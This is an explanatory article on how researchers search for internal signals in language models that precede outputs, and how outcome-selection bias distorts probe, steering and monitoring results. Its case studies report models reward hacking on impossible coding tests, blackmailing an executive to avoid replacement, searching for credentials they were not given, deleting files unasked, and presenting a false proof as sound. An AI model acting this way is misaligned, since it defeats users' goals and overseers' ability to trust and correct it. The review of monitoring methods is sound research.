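# Outcome-selection bias in the search for internal model states that precede an output

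## What it means to find an internal state that precedes an output

Outcome-selection bias is the error of choosing cases by their outcome and then searching the period before it for a cause or warning sign. In work on language models, a researcher might collect occasions on which a model gave a wrong answer or deleted a file, inspect the model's internal activity shortly before each one, and find a signal there. Even if the signal is real, it may not warn of the outcome or mark the moment of decision, and the choice of cases can make either conclusion look better supported than it is. Brain researchers have long had the same argument about the readiness potential, a slow build-up of brain activity before voluntary movements.

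Developers want monitors that stop a harmful action before it happens, but a monitor is of little use if its signal also appears in most harmless runs. Researchers also cite early signals as evidence that a model makes a decision before writing the reasoning that is supposed to explain it. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) investigates this possibility in models that use tools. The argument from early signals fails if the signal is something other than a decision.

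### From tokens to a single number

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, then a sampling procedure draws one and adds it to the text. A *run*, or rollout, is one complete output sampled this way for one prompt, including any reasoning and tool calls. A *prefix* is the prompt plus everything in the run up to a given token. When the model works as an agent, issuing commands to other software, the prefix also includes the results of those commands. Because sampling is random, one prompt can lead to many different runs, and two runs with identical prefixes can differ at the next token.

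The model passes the prefix through a stack of layers to produce the probabilities. At each layer it computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called the *hidden state*. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring work at Google DeepMind that uses one layer from the middle of the network, so a prompt of a thousand tokens yields a thousand vectors. In Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, each vector has 2,560 entries.

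A hidden state depends on the prefix, not on any later tokens. Sion (2026) concludes in *Before the Choice* that a hidden state therefore cannot contain knowledge that the input lacks, and that the open question is how the model represents, organises and perhaps uses what the input provides. When tokens are sampled randomly, a hidden state can carry information about which continuations are likely, but not about the outcomes of later random draws.

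Researchers reduce the thousands of numbers per token to one, because thousands are too many to interpret by eye. The most common tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property from hidden states. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses the simplest kind to detect instructions that an attacker has planted in material an agent reads. This probe computes z = w · h + b, where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, and b is a constant. A standard function converts z to a probability between 0 and 1. Kramár and colleagues add a threshold above which the system raises an alarm.

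A *concept vector* is computed by averaging hidden states, without training a classifier. To make vectors for 171 emotion words, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each emotion, with twelve stories on each of 100 topics. They averaged the hidden states over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. Projecting a later hidden state onto one of these vectors measures how strongly that concept is active at that token. The vectors also responded to content unrelated to emotion, so the researchers removed the main directions of variation found in neutral text. They expect that some contamination remains.

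A *feature* is one direction in a large dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few of these directions. The number at each token is the strength of that feature in the sum. With any of these tools, the numbers from a whole run can be plotted as a curve, and "the signal rises" means that the curve goes up.

A model does not necessarily use a signal that can be read from its hidden states. *Steering* tests whether it does by adding a vector to those states during generation and checking whether the output changes. When Sofroniew and colleagues added their "blissful" vector at the words describing an activity, the model's preference for that activity rose by 212 points on an Elo scale, a rating computed from pairwise choices; the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Other readable signals do not affect the output. *Decodability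 is Not Causality* (2026) ranked the same features by how much a probe relied on them and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them, and found only weak overlap between the rankings. Removing features that mattered only to the probe disrupted the probe's reading but did not change the model's behaviour.

### The usual recipe

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, searched for an internal state that precedes backtracking, where a reasoning model drops one approach and tries another, often with the word "Wait". They took 300 reasoning runs from a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and had GPT-4o mark where backtracking began. To get a vector, they averaged the hidden states from 8 to 13 tokens before each of these places and subtracted an overall average. They chose this window by trying a range of distances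 and keeping the one whose vector, when added during generation, produced the most backtracking words. The window usually covers the start of the preceding sentence. They take the fact that the vector comes from before the event to suggest that it is causally relevant to the decision to backtrack.

The general procedure is the same for any outcome. A researcher collects runs that contain the outcome and aligns them (a step called time-locking) at a reference point, such as the first token of the answer. At each distance before that point, the researcher averages the signal across runs or trains a classifier. The main result is the greatest distance at which the average differs from its baseline or the classifier performs better than chance.

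Classifiers are usually scored by *AUC* (or AUROC), the chance that the classifier scores a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a probe on the first step of a model's reasoning predicts whether the final answer will be right with an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.800 for a probe given the full reasoning. In a second model, the first-step AUC is 0.686. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds the signal within the first few reasoning tokens, even after balancing the problems for difficulty. Both papers compare successes with failures, which is better than averaging over failures alone.

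Suppose a company records 10,000 runs of a coding agent, and 100 of them end with the agent deleting a file it should have kept. An engineer takes those 100 runs, aligns them to the first token of the delete command, averages a probe's score across them, and sees the average climb well before the command appears. This doesn't show that the agent was already going to delete the file, or that an alarm on the probe would have prevented the deletion, because the engineer hasn't checked whether the score also climbs in the other 9,900 runs.

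Such accidents happen. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how an agent lost a week of Sebastien Guillemot's work. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* relays a now-deleted Reddit post about an agent that deleted 48,218 working files despite instructions to leave them alone.

### The backward question and the forward question

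The engineer's 100 runs show how often the signal was high before a deletion, P(signal | deletion). For a monitor, the engineer needs to know how often a deletion follows a high signal, P(deletion | signal). The engineer can't estimate this from the 100 runs alone, because all of them end in a deletion. Any run in which the signal rose and the agent kept the file is among the 9,900 that the engineer left out.

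The two answers can differ widely. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) tests a failure alarm on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. At one threshold, the alarm sounds before the point of no return in 88% of failed attempts, with a median lead of 190 steps. But it also sounds in 64% of successful attempts, so looking only at the failures would make it seem a better warning than it is. How many alarms are false in practice depends on the base rate, which is how often the robot fails.

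Ward and colleagues found places where their backtracking direction was present but the model did not backtrack, and others where the model backtracked without it. They concluded that they had found one component of the mechanism and that the rest was still unknown.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) is designed to test the forward question. It consists of 1,000 generated action sequences, paired as ethical and unethical, and a monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one. The score is F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unethical sequences caught. A linear probe scored 0.774, and human annotators averaged 0.907 after the researchers excluded those who scored below 0.3. The probe's score is less impressive than it looks, because half the sequences are unethical and a monitor that flags everything would therefore score 0.667. The even split is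 also unlike the coding agent's runs, of which one in a hundred goes wrong.

### Three ways a precursor can mislead

A precursor may carry no information about the outcome. Suppose the probe's score climbs in every run as the agent finishes its task and starts tidying up. The average over the 100 deletion runs will show the climb, but so would an average over harmless runs at a comparable moment, which the engineer did not compute. The climb comes before nearly every deletion but is useless for predicting one. Ward and colleagues' direction partly shares this problem. It was present across much of the text and did not track backtracking cleanly when they used it as a probe, although adding it to the hidden states reliably produced backtracking in the reasoning model. A vector can therefore change the output under steering and still be a poor predictor of what the model will do without steering.

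Perhaps more often, the signal is informative about something else, such as the prompt. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. The paper's predictor uses no information from the runs themselves. It gives every attempt at the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task 0.9. Of the 100 pairs of one failure and one success, it ranks 81 correctly (nine failures on the hard task against nine successes on the easy one), ties on 18, and gets one wrong, for an AUC of 0.900. Within either task its AUC is 0.5. If most of the company's deletions came from requests to free disk space, a probe that only detected such requests would score well in the same way, but it could not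 distinguish runs that end in a deletion from runs with the same prompt that don't.

An internal state that precedes an output may also represent only the next word. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) aligned reasoning runs to the first mention of the answer in the conclusion. Sixteen tokens before that point, a probe recovered the final answer in 18.2% of cases, about the same as guessing. It recovered the answer in 39.3% of cases at four tokens and 85.7% at one. To find out what the probe was detecting, they tested places where the model was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. There, a probe recovered the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time, while a probe for the final answer succeeded 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% for guessing. The result does not hold in every setting. With a different model, multiple-choice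 exam questions and a different probe, the final answer was easier to recover than the candidate about to appear. Still, a probe that fires one token before a delete command may be detecting little more than the command's name.

A precursor can also predict an outcome but mislead about when it was settled. *Commitment* is the point after which the outcome is settled or nearly so, and a signal can indicate that an outcome has become more likely long before that point. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* suggests that a strong first-step signal in one model reflects early commitment to a flawed path. The AUC of 0.787 is consistent with that interpretation if the probe detects a settled error imperfectly, but it is equally consistent with a hard problem that made an error more likely and left plenty of room for recovery. The paper's subtitle describes the signal as diagnostic,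 not causal. Sion cautions more generally that "pre-output" means only that the measurement came before the response, and the model may or may not have committed by then.

The outcome itself can be just as hard to date. In the incident that Tom's Hardware describes, the agent was testing a safeguard, and the test correctly identified the home directory as dangerous to delete. The test's cleanup step then deleted the directory, because the agent had used the same variable name for both the test and its cleanup. The fault was in the code before the cleanup ran. Given the same hidden states, a researcher who measured back from the delete command would report a longer warning time than one who measured back from the line with the reused name.

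## The view that an answer readable early was decided early

Several research groups argue that when a language model writes out its reasoning before answering (its "chain of thought"), it has often settled on an answer before the first word of reasoning, and the text mainly justifies that answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) calls this *post-hoc reasoning*. If these groups are right, deleting the reasoning should rarely change the answer, and a probe should be able to read the answer from the model's hidden state before the reasoning begins. Pushing the hidden state along the direction that the probe reads should change the answer, and the reasoning should change to fit the new one.

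They also explain why training might produce this behaviour. A model that is already confident gains little by working the answer out again. If it makes a mistake partway through its reasoning, it may do better to return to its first answer than to continue from the mistake.

*Therefore I am. I Think* extends the view from answers to actions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests the view on two much larger models, and *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probe with a score computed from the model's output probabilities. The studies differ in which runs they keep, where they take readings and what they compare those readings with.

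| Study | Runs kept | Reference point | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | For the probe, runs with a readable answer; for steering, runs that were correct beforehand | Last token of the prompt | Yes answers against no answers; for steering, random vectors of equal length |
| *Therefore I am. I Think* | Runs with and without a tool call; for steering, 100 held-out examples per direction, chosen by the unsteered action | Just before the first reasoning token, then set fractions of the reasoning | Tool call against no tool call; for steering, the same example unsteered, and an unrelated vector |
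| Boppana and colleagues | Responses to held-out exam questions, right or wrong | Fraction of the reasoning completed | Probe against a forced answer and a second model that reads the text |
| Zhang and colleagues | All 352 runs, with the lead averaged over the 350 that have a commitment time | First token at which a program can identify the verdict | The score of one verdict against that of the other |

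### Reading the answer from the prompt

Cox and colleagues tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four yes-or-no tasks. The models had to judge whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For each of the 20 combinations of model and task, the researchers took 50 correct runs, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and had the model answer again. In 18 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. But the early answer could still be revised. When the researchers replaced the original reasoning with a misleading argument, more than half of the answers on the anachronism task changed in every model.

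To build the probe, they averaged the hidden states for training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference between the two averages. They read the hidden state at the colon of "Let's think step by step:", which ends the prompt, and scored each new question by how closely its hidden state aligned with that difference. At the best layer, the AUC was at least 0.988 on anachronisms and social judgements in all five models, and between 0.808 and 0.961 on sport.

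On logical deduction it was only 0.688 to 0.878. Reasoning also helped most on this task, raising the larger Gemma model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. Cox and colleagues infer that the model computes these answers while it reasons. In a more extreme case, Han and colleagues' model solved 98.7% of their synthetic puzzles after reasoning, but a probe on the prompt recovered its final answer 17.8% of the time, no better than guessing. The view therefore applies to questions that a model can answer without much reasoning.

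*Therefore I am. I Think* reports similar results for the choice of whether to call a tool. It tests two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on When2Call and on a second benchmark assembled from parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Each example gives the model a request and a list of tools, which may not include a suitable one. Just before the first reasoning token, a probe predicted whether the model would call a tool. Its AUC was above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark combinations and above 0.90 in the fourth.

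The AUC then fell about 5% of the way into the reasoning and climbed back almost to 1 by the end. The paper suggests that thinking introduces uncertainty, but the dip may come from the probe. Boppana and colleagues found that a probe given a single token from an arbitrary point in the reasoning predicted the answer barely better than chance, while one that pooled all the tokens up to that point did well. The tool probes' predictions at the start and end of the reasoning matched in over 80% of cases. In some of the other cases, the reasoning may have changed the choice.

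### A decision or a feature of the prompt

If the probe is placed at the end of the prompt, a researcher can fix the point of measurement before knowing the outcome, because every run has a last prompt token and later output doesn't change its position. To measure ten tokens before the answer, the researcher must first find the answer, and its position varies between runs and may depend on how the run went. Han and colleagues' objection that a probe may be detecting the next word is also weaker at the end of the prompt, because the next word there begins the reasoning and does not state the answer.

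The same position also limits what the probe can show. Before the model generates any reasoning, all runs from one prompt have the same hidden state, so the probe gives them the same score. Like the failure predictor that used only the task, the probe can succeed only by distinguishing between prompts, and it could do that by detecting a property of the question.

This could easily happen with the second tool benchmark, which combines simple requests that one of the available tools can serve and requests that none of them can. A probe that detected only which group a request came from would predict the model's actions well if the model usually acted sensibly.

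Cox and colleagues' results rule out the simplest form of this objection. Qwen 2.5 3B answered 78.8% of the anachronism questions correctly, and the probe predicted its answers, both right and wrong, with an AUC of 0.996. A probe that detected only real anachronisms would mispredict about a fifth of the answers. The signal must therefore track the model's own interpretation of the sentence, including its mistakes.

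That interpretation need not be a decision. When Cox and colleagues looked for the words that the probe's direction makes most likely, they found general concepts such as "impossible" more often than answer labels, though the list for the smallest Gemma model also contains much noise, such as "amsmath", the name of a typesetting package. They consider it reasonable to call such a concept the pre-committed answer if an observer could infer the answer from its presence alone. In this sense, a model has already decided if it represents an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima as out of place. But "decided" can also mean that later reasoning will not change the answer, and a probe reading taken before that reasoning cannot establish this.

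### Steering the early signal

To test whether the models use the signal, Cox and colleagues added the probe's direction to the hidden state at every token after the prompt, pushing correct runs towards the opposite answer. For comparison, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to that direction. The probe's direction flipped more answers for every model and task, and the gap was widest in the two largest models. But at high strengths, even the random vectors flipped about half of the answers, as one would expect from a model guessing between two options.

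When steering produced a wrong answer, the researchers used GPT-5-mini to check whether the reasoning contained false premises and whether the conclusion followed. They had predicted two kinds of failure. In *confabulation*, the model produces a false premise that supports the new answer. In one steered run, for example, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and so called a sentence about him plausible. In *non-entailment*, the premises are true but the answer does not follow from them. In another run, the model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they were.

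Cox and colleagues treat confabulation as a sign that steering leaves the model's ability to reason intact, because the false premise has to support the conclusion. They take non-entailment as evidence that the answer can change without the written reasoning leading to it. Many flipped runs fit neither description. In a random sample of 200, drawn to check the judge's consistency, the judge had originally labelled 47 runs confabulation, 40 non-entailment and 108 *hallucination*, meaning that a premise was false and the conclusion did not follow either. Those 108 look more like damaged reasoning than rationalisation. Steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have acted directly on the answer word. The researchers acknowledge this and leave open whether steering altered an earlier commitment.

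In *Therefore I am. I Think*, the steering vector is the difference between the average hidden state before runs with a tool call and the average before runs without one. Adding it induced calls the model would not otherwise have made, and subtracting it suppressed calls the model would have made. The abstract reports that between 7% and 79% of choices flipped, depending on the model and benchmark. At the strongest settings with reasoning switched on, the lowest rate was 11%, for suppressing GLM-Z1-9B's calls on When2Call, and the highest was 79%, for inducing the same model's calls on the other benchmark. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no choices.

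The reasoning often adapted to the new choice. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool sets the volume. The unsteered model explains that it cannot play music, while the steered model produces reasoning that leads to setting the volume to 100. Two judge models agreed on labels for 58 of the calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, and in 53 of those they found that the reasoning had invented facts, default values or user intentions. The paper interprets this as rationalisation, but the "Baby Shark" run would look much the same if the steering vector represented the availability of a suitable tool.

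Another comparison in the paper gives some evidence against this view. Steering had less effect on Qwen3-4B when reasoning was switched off. On When2Call, it induced calls in 29% of cases without reasoning and 62% with it, and suppressed them in 18% without reasoning and 49% with it. If the reasoning merely justified a choice already made, steering should work about as well without it. Some of the effect probably passes through the written reasoning, although a longer output also gives the steering vector more tokens to act on.

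Cox and colleagues had little success steering the one reasoning model they tried, GPT-OSS 20B. Its AUC on anachronisms exceeded 0.9, but steering flipped barely more answers than the random vectors did. They speculate that models trained to reason depend more on what they write.

### Easy questions and stopping early

Boppana and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science problems. They predicted each run's final answer from partial reasoning in three ways. A probe pooled the hidden states of all the tokens so far. *Forced answering* cut the reasoning short and made the model choose a letter immediately. Gemini 2.5 Flash read the partial reasoning and reported which answer the text indicated, if any.

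On the easy questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, well before the text revealed the answer. On the hard ones, all three methods began near chance and improved together. The researchers call the first pattern *performative* reasoning and measure it by the difference between the rates at which the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy rise during the run. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS, the contrast was weaker, with 0.435 on the easy questions and 0.227 on the hard ones.

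In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 easy runs, the probe's confidence in an answer started at 90% or higher and never fell below 90%. These runs contained 0.020 changes of course per step, such as backtracking or a sudden realisation, compared with 0.045 in the others. This fits the idea that visible hesitation reflects real uncertainty. But Boppana and colleagues selected the confident runs using the probe's readings through to the end, so the comparison does not show how often a 90% reading lasts. In one of their examples, a question about Python syntax, the probe's confidence in one option rose to 90%, but at step 38 the model turned to the difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and both the text and the probe moved to another answer.

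In DeepSeek-R1, the probe also beat chance before the prompt had ended. The model had not yet started reasoning, so the probe's signal must have come from the part of the question already given and what the model had learned about the subject.

The probe can save computation if an answer taken early is usually as good as one taken later, whether or not the model has already decided. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and took the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy on the easy questions and saved 68% of the tokens. On the hard questions, an 80% threshold kept the same share of accuracy and saved 50%. (The abstract gives savings of up to 80% and 30%, respectively, with similar accuracy.) These results show that much of the reasoning was unnecessary for accuracy, but without a steering experiment they do not show that the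 early state caused the answer.

### Defining the moment of commitment

Zhang and colleagues define commitment without a probe. At any point in a run, a model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, including ones it is not about to write. For a prefix x and a continuation y made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the score is the log-probability of writing y next:

S(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

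They compute this for continuations that state a verdict, such as "Verdict: yes" and "Verdict: no", adding the probabilities together if several wordings count as the same answer. The difference is the log-odds score:

δ = S(yes | x) − S(no | x)

A positive δ favours yes and a negative one favours no. At δ = 2, yes has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%, if the model must choose between the two verdicts. That condition matters, because in the middle of a sum neither verdict is likely to come next, and δ then compares two improbable continuations. Three definitions follow:

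- *Answer onset* is the first token at which a simple program can identify the verdict in the text.
- *Commitment time* is the earliest token before onset at which δ favours the eventual verdict by at least 2 and after which it never switches sides before onset.
- *Lead* is the number of tokens from commitment time to answer onset.

The experiments applied these definitions to Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In the main task, the model judged whether the sum of four numbers was even by filling in five lines: two partial sums, the total, its parity and the verdict. Two variants reworded the prompt or the verdict, and a third asked whether one sum was larger than another. The mean lead was 17.4 tokens in the main task, 19.7 and 17.2 in the reworded versions, and 31.1 in the comparison task. The score tracks the verdict the model will give, whether or not that verdict is correct, and in eight comparison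 runs the model committed early to a wrong one.

These means overstate the typical lead in the parity tasks, where the medians are 9 or 10 tokens. The template also has the model write "even" or "odd" on the line before the verdict. The program that looks for the verdict ignores that line, so for the last few tokens of the lead the answer is already in the text, worded differently. In a rerun with stricter formatting, the mean lead fell to between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens on parity and to 13.7 on comparison.

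A researcher can find the commitment time only by looking back from a finished run. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rule that works without hindsight, stopping as soon as δ reached 2 in either direction with the same sign at the last three available positions. On the parity tasks, the verdict favoured at that point matched the eventual one in only 51% to 52% of runs, which is about chance. The rule usually fired within a token of the start, so δ already strongly favoured one verdict before the model had done any arithmetic. On the comparison task, the rule matched the eventual verdict 95% of the time. Rules tuned on part of the stricter rerun and tested on the rest matched it in 89% to 100% of runs, but they fired only after the model was at least a third of the way through its response, and at least 65% of the way through on parity.

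All of these runs used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. This makes a run reproducible, but it means researchers cannot test commitment by restarting the run partway through and checking whether the answer changes. The model will write the same remaining text however evenly balanced the probabilities were. Zhang and colleagues point out that such agreement is a tautology, and they use δ because it measures the probabilities themselves. Still, each prompt has only one possible ending, so the experiment cannot show how often random sampling would have led to the other verdict after the supposed commitment. They leave sampled runs to future work.

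The researchers' steering test was a small pilot. At the greatest strength, δ moved in the intended direction at 68% of the points tested. The average shift was 0.115, but δ was typically about 2.58 away from changing sides, and the favoured verdict switched at 1.6% of points. When they let the steered model finish a few runs, none of its final answers changed.

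## The view that internal states warn of misconduct before it happens

If some internal state makes misconduct more likely, a monitor could detect that state and trigger closer scrutiny before the outcome is settled, even if the model has not decided anything. In the public summary of their study of emotion concepts, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a spike in the vectors for desperation or panic could serve as an early warning that a model is about to misbehave. They think such a monitor might work better than a watchlist of specific bad behaviours, because desperation can arise in many situations.

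Another advantage of the proposal is that the emotion vectors come from stories, not from runs that ended in misconduct. The choice of misconduct episodes therefore cannot have shaped the vectors, although it can still affect what they appear to show.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) applies the same method to a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released in April to selected partners only. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tests a related idea on three open models. To support the view, researchers need steering experiments to show that a state promotes misconduct, and a comparison with harmless runs to show that the state is more common before misconduct than at other times.

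| Analysis | Episodes | Time zero | Episodes without the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues, cheating on code | One transcript; no selection rule given | None; readings cover the whole transcript | No average reported |
| Sofroniew and colleagues, blackmail | One transcript; separately, six prompts with 50 runs each | For the six prompts, the end of the prompt and the fixed opening of the reply | Prompts that led to less blackmail |
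| Anthropic, repeated failure | Two transcripts; no selection rule given | None; readings cover the whole transcript | None described |
| Anthropic, destructive actions | Real coding sessions; number not given | The destructive command | Turns before a harmless pause to think, in similar sessions |
| Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues, main test | 48 runs that cheated | First edit to a test file | 48 runs that did not cheat, at the median cheating turn |

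### Desperation before cheating and blackmail

Sofroniew and colleagues averaged over the stories for the 171 vectors starting at the fiftieth token of each story, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then checked that the vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. When they raised the Tylenol dose that a user reported taking to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

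The first case study concerns *reward hacking*, in which a model passes a test in a way that defeats the test's purpose. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a function that sums a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The lists in the tests all happened to contain evenly spaced numbers, which a formula can sum almost instantly, so a function that looks for this pattern can pass without solving the general problem. The "desperate" vector stayed low during the first attempt, rose with each failure, and was high as the model turned to the formula. It fell when the tests passed, partly recovered while the model rechecked its work, and then fell again.

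This is a single transcript. Without steering, the model cheated on the task 30% of the time, so in most runs it faced the same impossible limit and did not cheat. The researchers quote one of these runs, in which the model concluded that the test might be too strict. They do not report the vector's activation across the runs without cheating, and it may well have risen there too, since those runs also contained repeated failures.

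In the second case study, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company, and learns that the executive who is about to restrict its abilities is having an affair. The researchers used an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version showed too much awareness of being tested to ever blackmail anyone in this scenario. In the example transcript, the "desperate" vector was high while the model noted that seven minutes remained and planned its threat. But the vector had already jumped earlier, when the model read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair quiet. The vectors represent the emotion most relevant to the nearby text, whichever character it belongs to, rather than a lasting state of the assistant. A monitor would therefore have to distinguish desperation in the emails the assistant reads from the assistant's own.

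The researchers wrote six versions of the blackmail prompt and sampled 50 runs from each. The versions that produced the most blackmail had higher "desperate" readings and lower "calm" readings, both in the prompt and in the fixed words that open the reply. These readings come before the outcome, but they are identical for all 50 runs from a prompt, so they cannot predict which of those runs will end in blackmail. The researchers found a similar pattern when they averaged the vectors over each full reply, but that average includes the tokens in which the model writes the threat. They do not report comparing blackmailing runs with the other runs from the same prompt.

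### Changing the state to change the behaviour

The steering evidence is much stronger. In a scenario where another AI system is about to replace Alex, the unsteered early snapshot resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. (The paper gives this figure for that one scenario, while the public summary by Sofroniew and colleagues gives it for a suite of scenarios.) Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the average length of a hidden state raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect. Subtracting it raised the rate to 66%, and adding it lowered the rate to zero.

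Steering had a similar effect on reward hacking across seven impossible coding tasks. The rate was about 5% with the "desperate" vector at −0.1 and about 70% at +0.1. Sofroniew and colleagues call this a fourteen-fold increase, but it compares two steered conditions, so the increase over unsteered behaviour must be smaller. On the list task, where the unsteered rate was 30%, the model cheated in every run at +0.05 and in none at −0.05.

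Other emotions had less simple effects. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so an emotion's pleasantness alone can't explain its effect. Reducing "nervous" increased blackmail, and the steered model expressed few moral doubts. Adding "angry" increased blackmail at low strength, but at high strength the model exposed the affair to the whole company. This gave up its leverage and lowered the blackmail rate without improving its conduct. Strong steering against "calm" often had the same result.

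In the list task, the model cheated in the run steered towards desperation, but its prose was composed and methodical. In a run steered against calm, the output was full of capital letters and explicitly questioned whether the model was supposed to cheat. This supports monitoring hidden states as well as text, because the state that promotes cheating may not show in what the model writes.

Even so, a vector that changes behaviour under steering can be a poor predictor of behaviour without it, as Ward and colleagues' vector was. The list task and the blackmail prompts also provide little evidence of how often misconduct follows when desperation rises by itself.

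### Opposite signals in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic states in the findings of its welfare assessment that representations of negative emotion precede behaviours such as reward hacking. In the detailed account, it reports only that this happened "in some cases", and it illustrates the pattern of rising distress with two transcripts.

In the first, the model tried to prove an algebraic inequality that could not be proved as stated. The "desperate" vector rose through the genuine attempts and dropped when the model settled for a trivial case, with the free variables set to zero. It spiked again when the model doubted that this would work. After 56 iterations of this approach, the model confidently presented an incorrect proof, and the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose.

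In the second example, the tool for running commands returned no output. The "frustrated" vector peaked early, while "desperate" built up gradually as the model tried stranger and stranger workarounds over 847 attempts. By the end it was writing and rewriting an apology for being unable to answer. Anthropic describes no reward hack in this run, so in one of its two examples the rise in "desperate" preceded an admission of failure. Anthropic does not report how many runs it examined, how it chose these two, or how often the same rise occurred without a hack.

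Anthropic does average over episodes of another kind of distress, which it calls answer thrashing. In roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, the model repeatedly tries to write one word or number and produces another. Across 40 examples, vectors such as "stubborn" and "outraged" spiked at the first wrong answer, stayed high while the thrashing continued, and returned to normal when the model recovered. Anthropic mentions no comparison with ordinary mistakes. Because the spike comes with the first error, it would be a poor warning of that error, though it might warn of the thrashing that follows.

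The analysis of destructive actions is more informative, and its result is the opposite. These are hard-to-reverse actions that the user did not authorise, such as deleting files without being asked or altering a live database in answer to a diagnostic question. Anthropic's researchers found real cases in the company's own use of its coding agent, Claude Code. They cut each transcript just before the destructive action and sampled new continuations from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, in which the problem was more pronounced than in the final version.

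Adding positive emotion vectors such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model less likely to stop and think and more likely to act destructively. Adding negative emotion vectors such as "frustration" and "paranoia" had the opposite effect, as did adding *persona vectors* for careful characters, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious". The researchers made the persona vectors by contrasting hidden states from a model prompted to act with different personalities. Anthropic suggests that positive emotion leads the model to act at once, while negative emotion makes it pause and identify the risk.

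The researchers then compared turns from unsteered transcripts, setting those before a destructive command against those before a harmless passage of thinking in otherwise similar transcripts. On average, positive emotion vectors were higher before the destructive commands, and negative emotion and carefulness vectors were lower. Anthropic does not report how many transcripts it used or how it judged similarity, but this comparison, unlike the failure transcripts, includes episodes in which the harm did not occur.

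Even so, the two groups differ in more than harm, because the model issues a command in one and stops to think in the other. The positive vectors might therefore indicate only that the model is about to act without pausing, as it presumably does before many harmless commands. A comparison with those commands would show whether the signal is related to destruction, but Anthropic doesn't describe one.

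One of its steering experiments raises a further difficulty for monitors. In a run where the model had searched for credentials it had not been given, the researchers varied the strength of a feature for unsafe and risky code. Lowering it led the model to pursue the task by ordinary means, and raising it also reduced the search, because the model more often flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate steering increased misconduct before refusals took over at higher strengths. Anthropic infers that the feature represents both the forbidden action and disapproval of it. If so, a high reading could come before either misconduct or a refusal.

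Anthropic also started from the signal and searched for misconduct. During training, its researchers regularly sampled transcripts and flagged those in which a worrying feature's peak activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. They grouped the flagged transcripts, discarded groups where the feature had fired for harmless reasons, such as the model reading about deception, and reviewed the most concerning by hand. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for the files used to score its work. The method can clearly find misconduct worth examining, but in this case the feature fired during the search rather than before it, and Anthropic does not report what share of the flagged transcripts contained misconduct.

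### Emotions or situations

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, points out that these findings are in tension. Negative emotion protects against misconduct in the destructive-action experiments, but a negative emotion precedes it in the failure transcripts. Anthropic presents the first result in its alignment assessment and the second in its welfare assessment, and does not connect them. The contrast with Sonnet 4.5 is even sharper, since "calm" suppressed cheating and blackmail in that model, whereas the closely related "peaceful" and "relaxed" promoted destructive actions in Mythos Preview.

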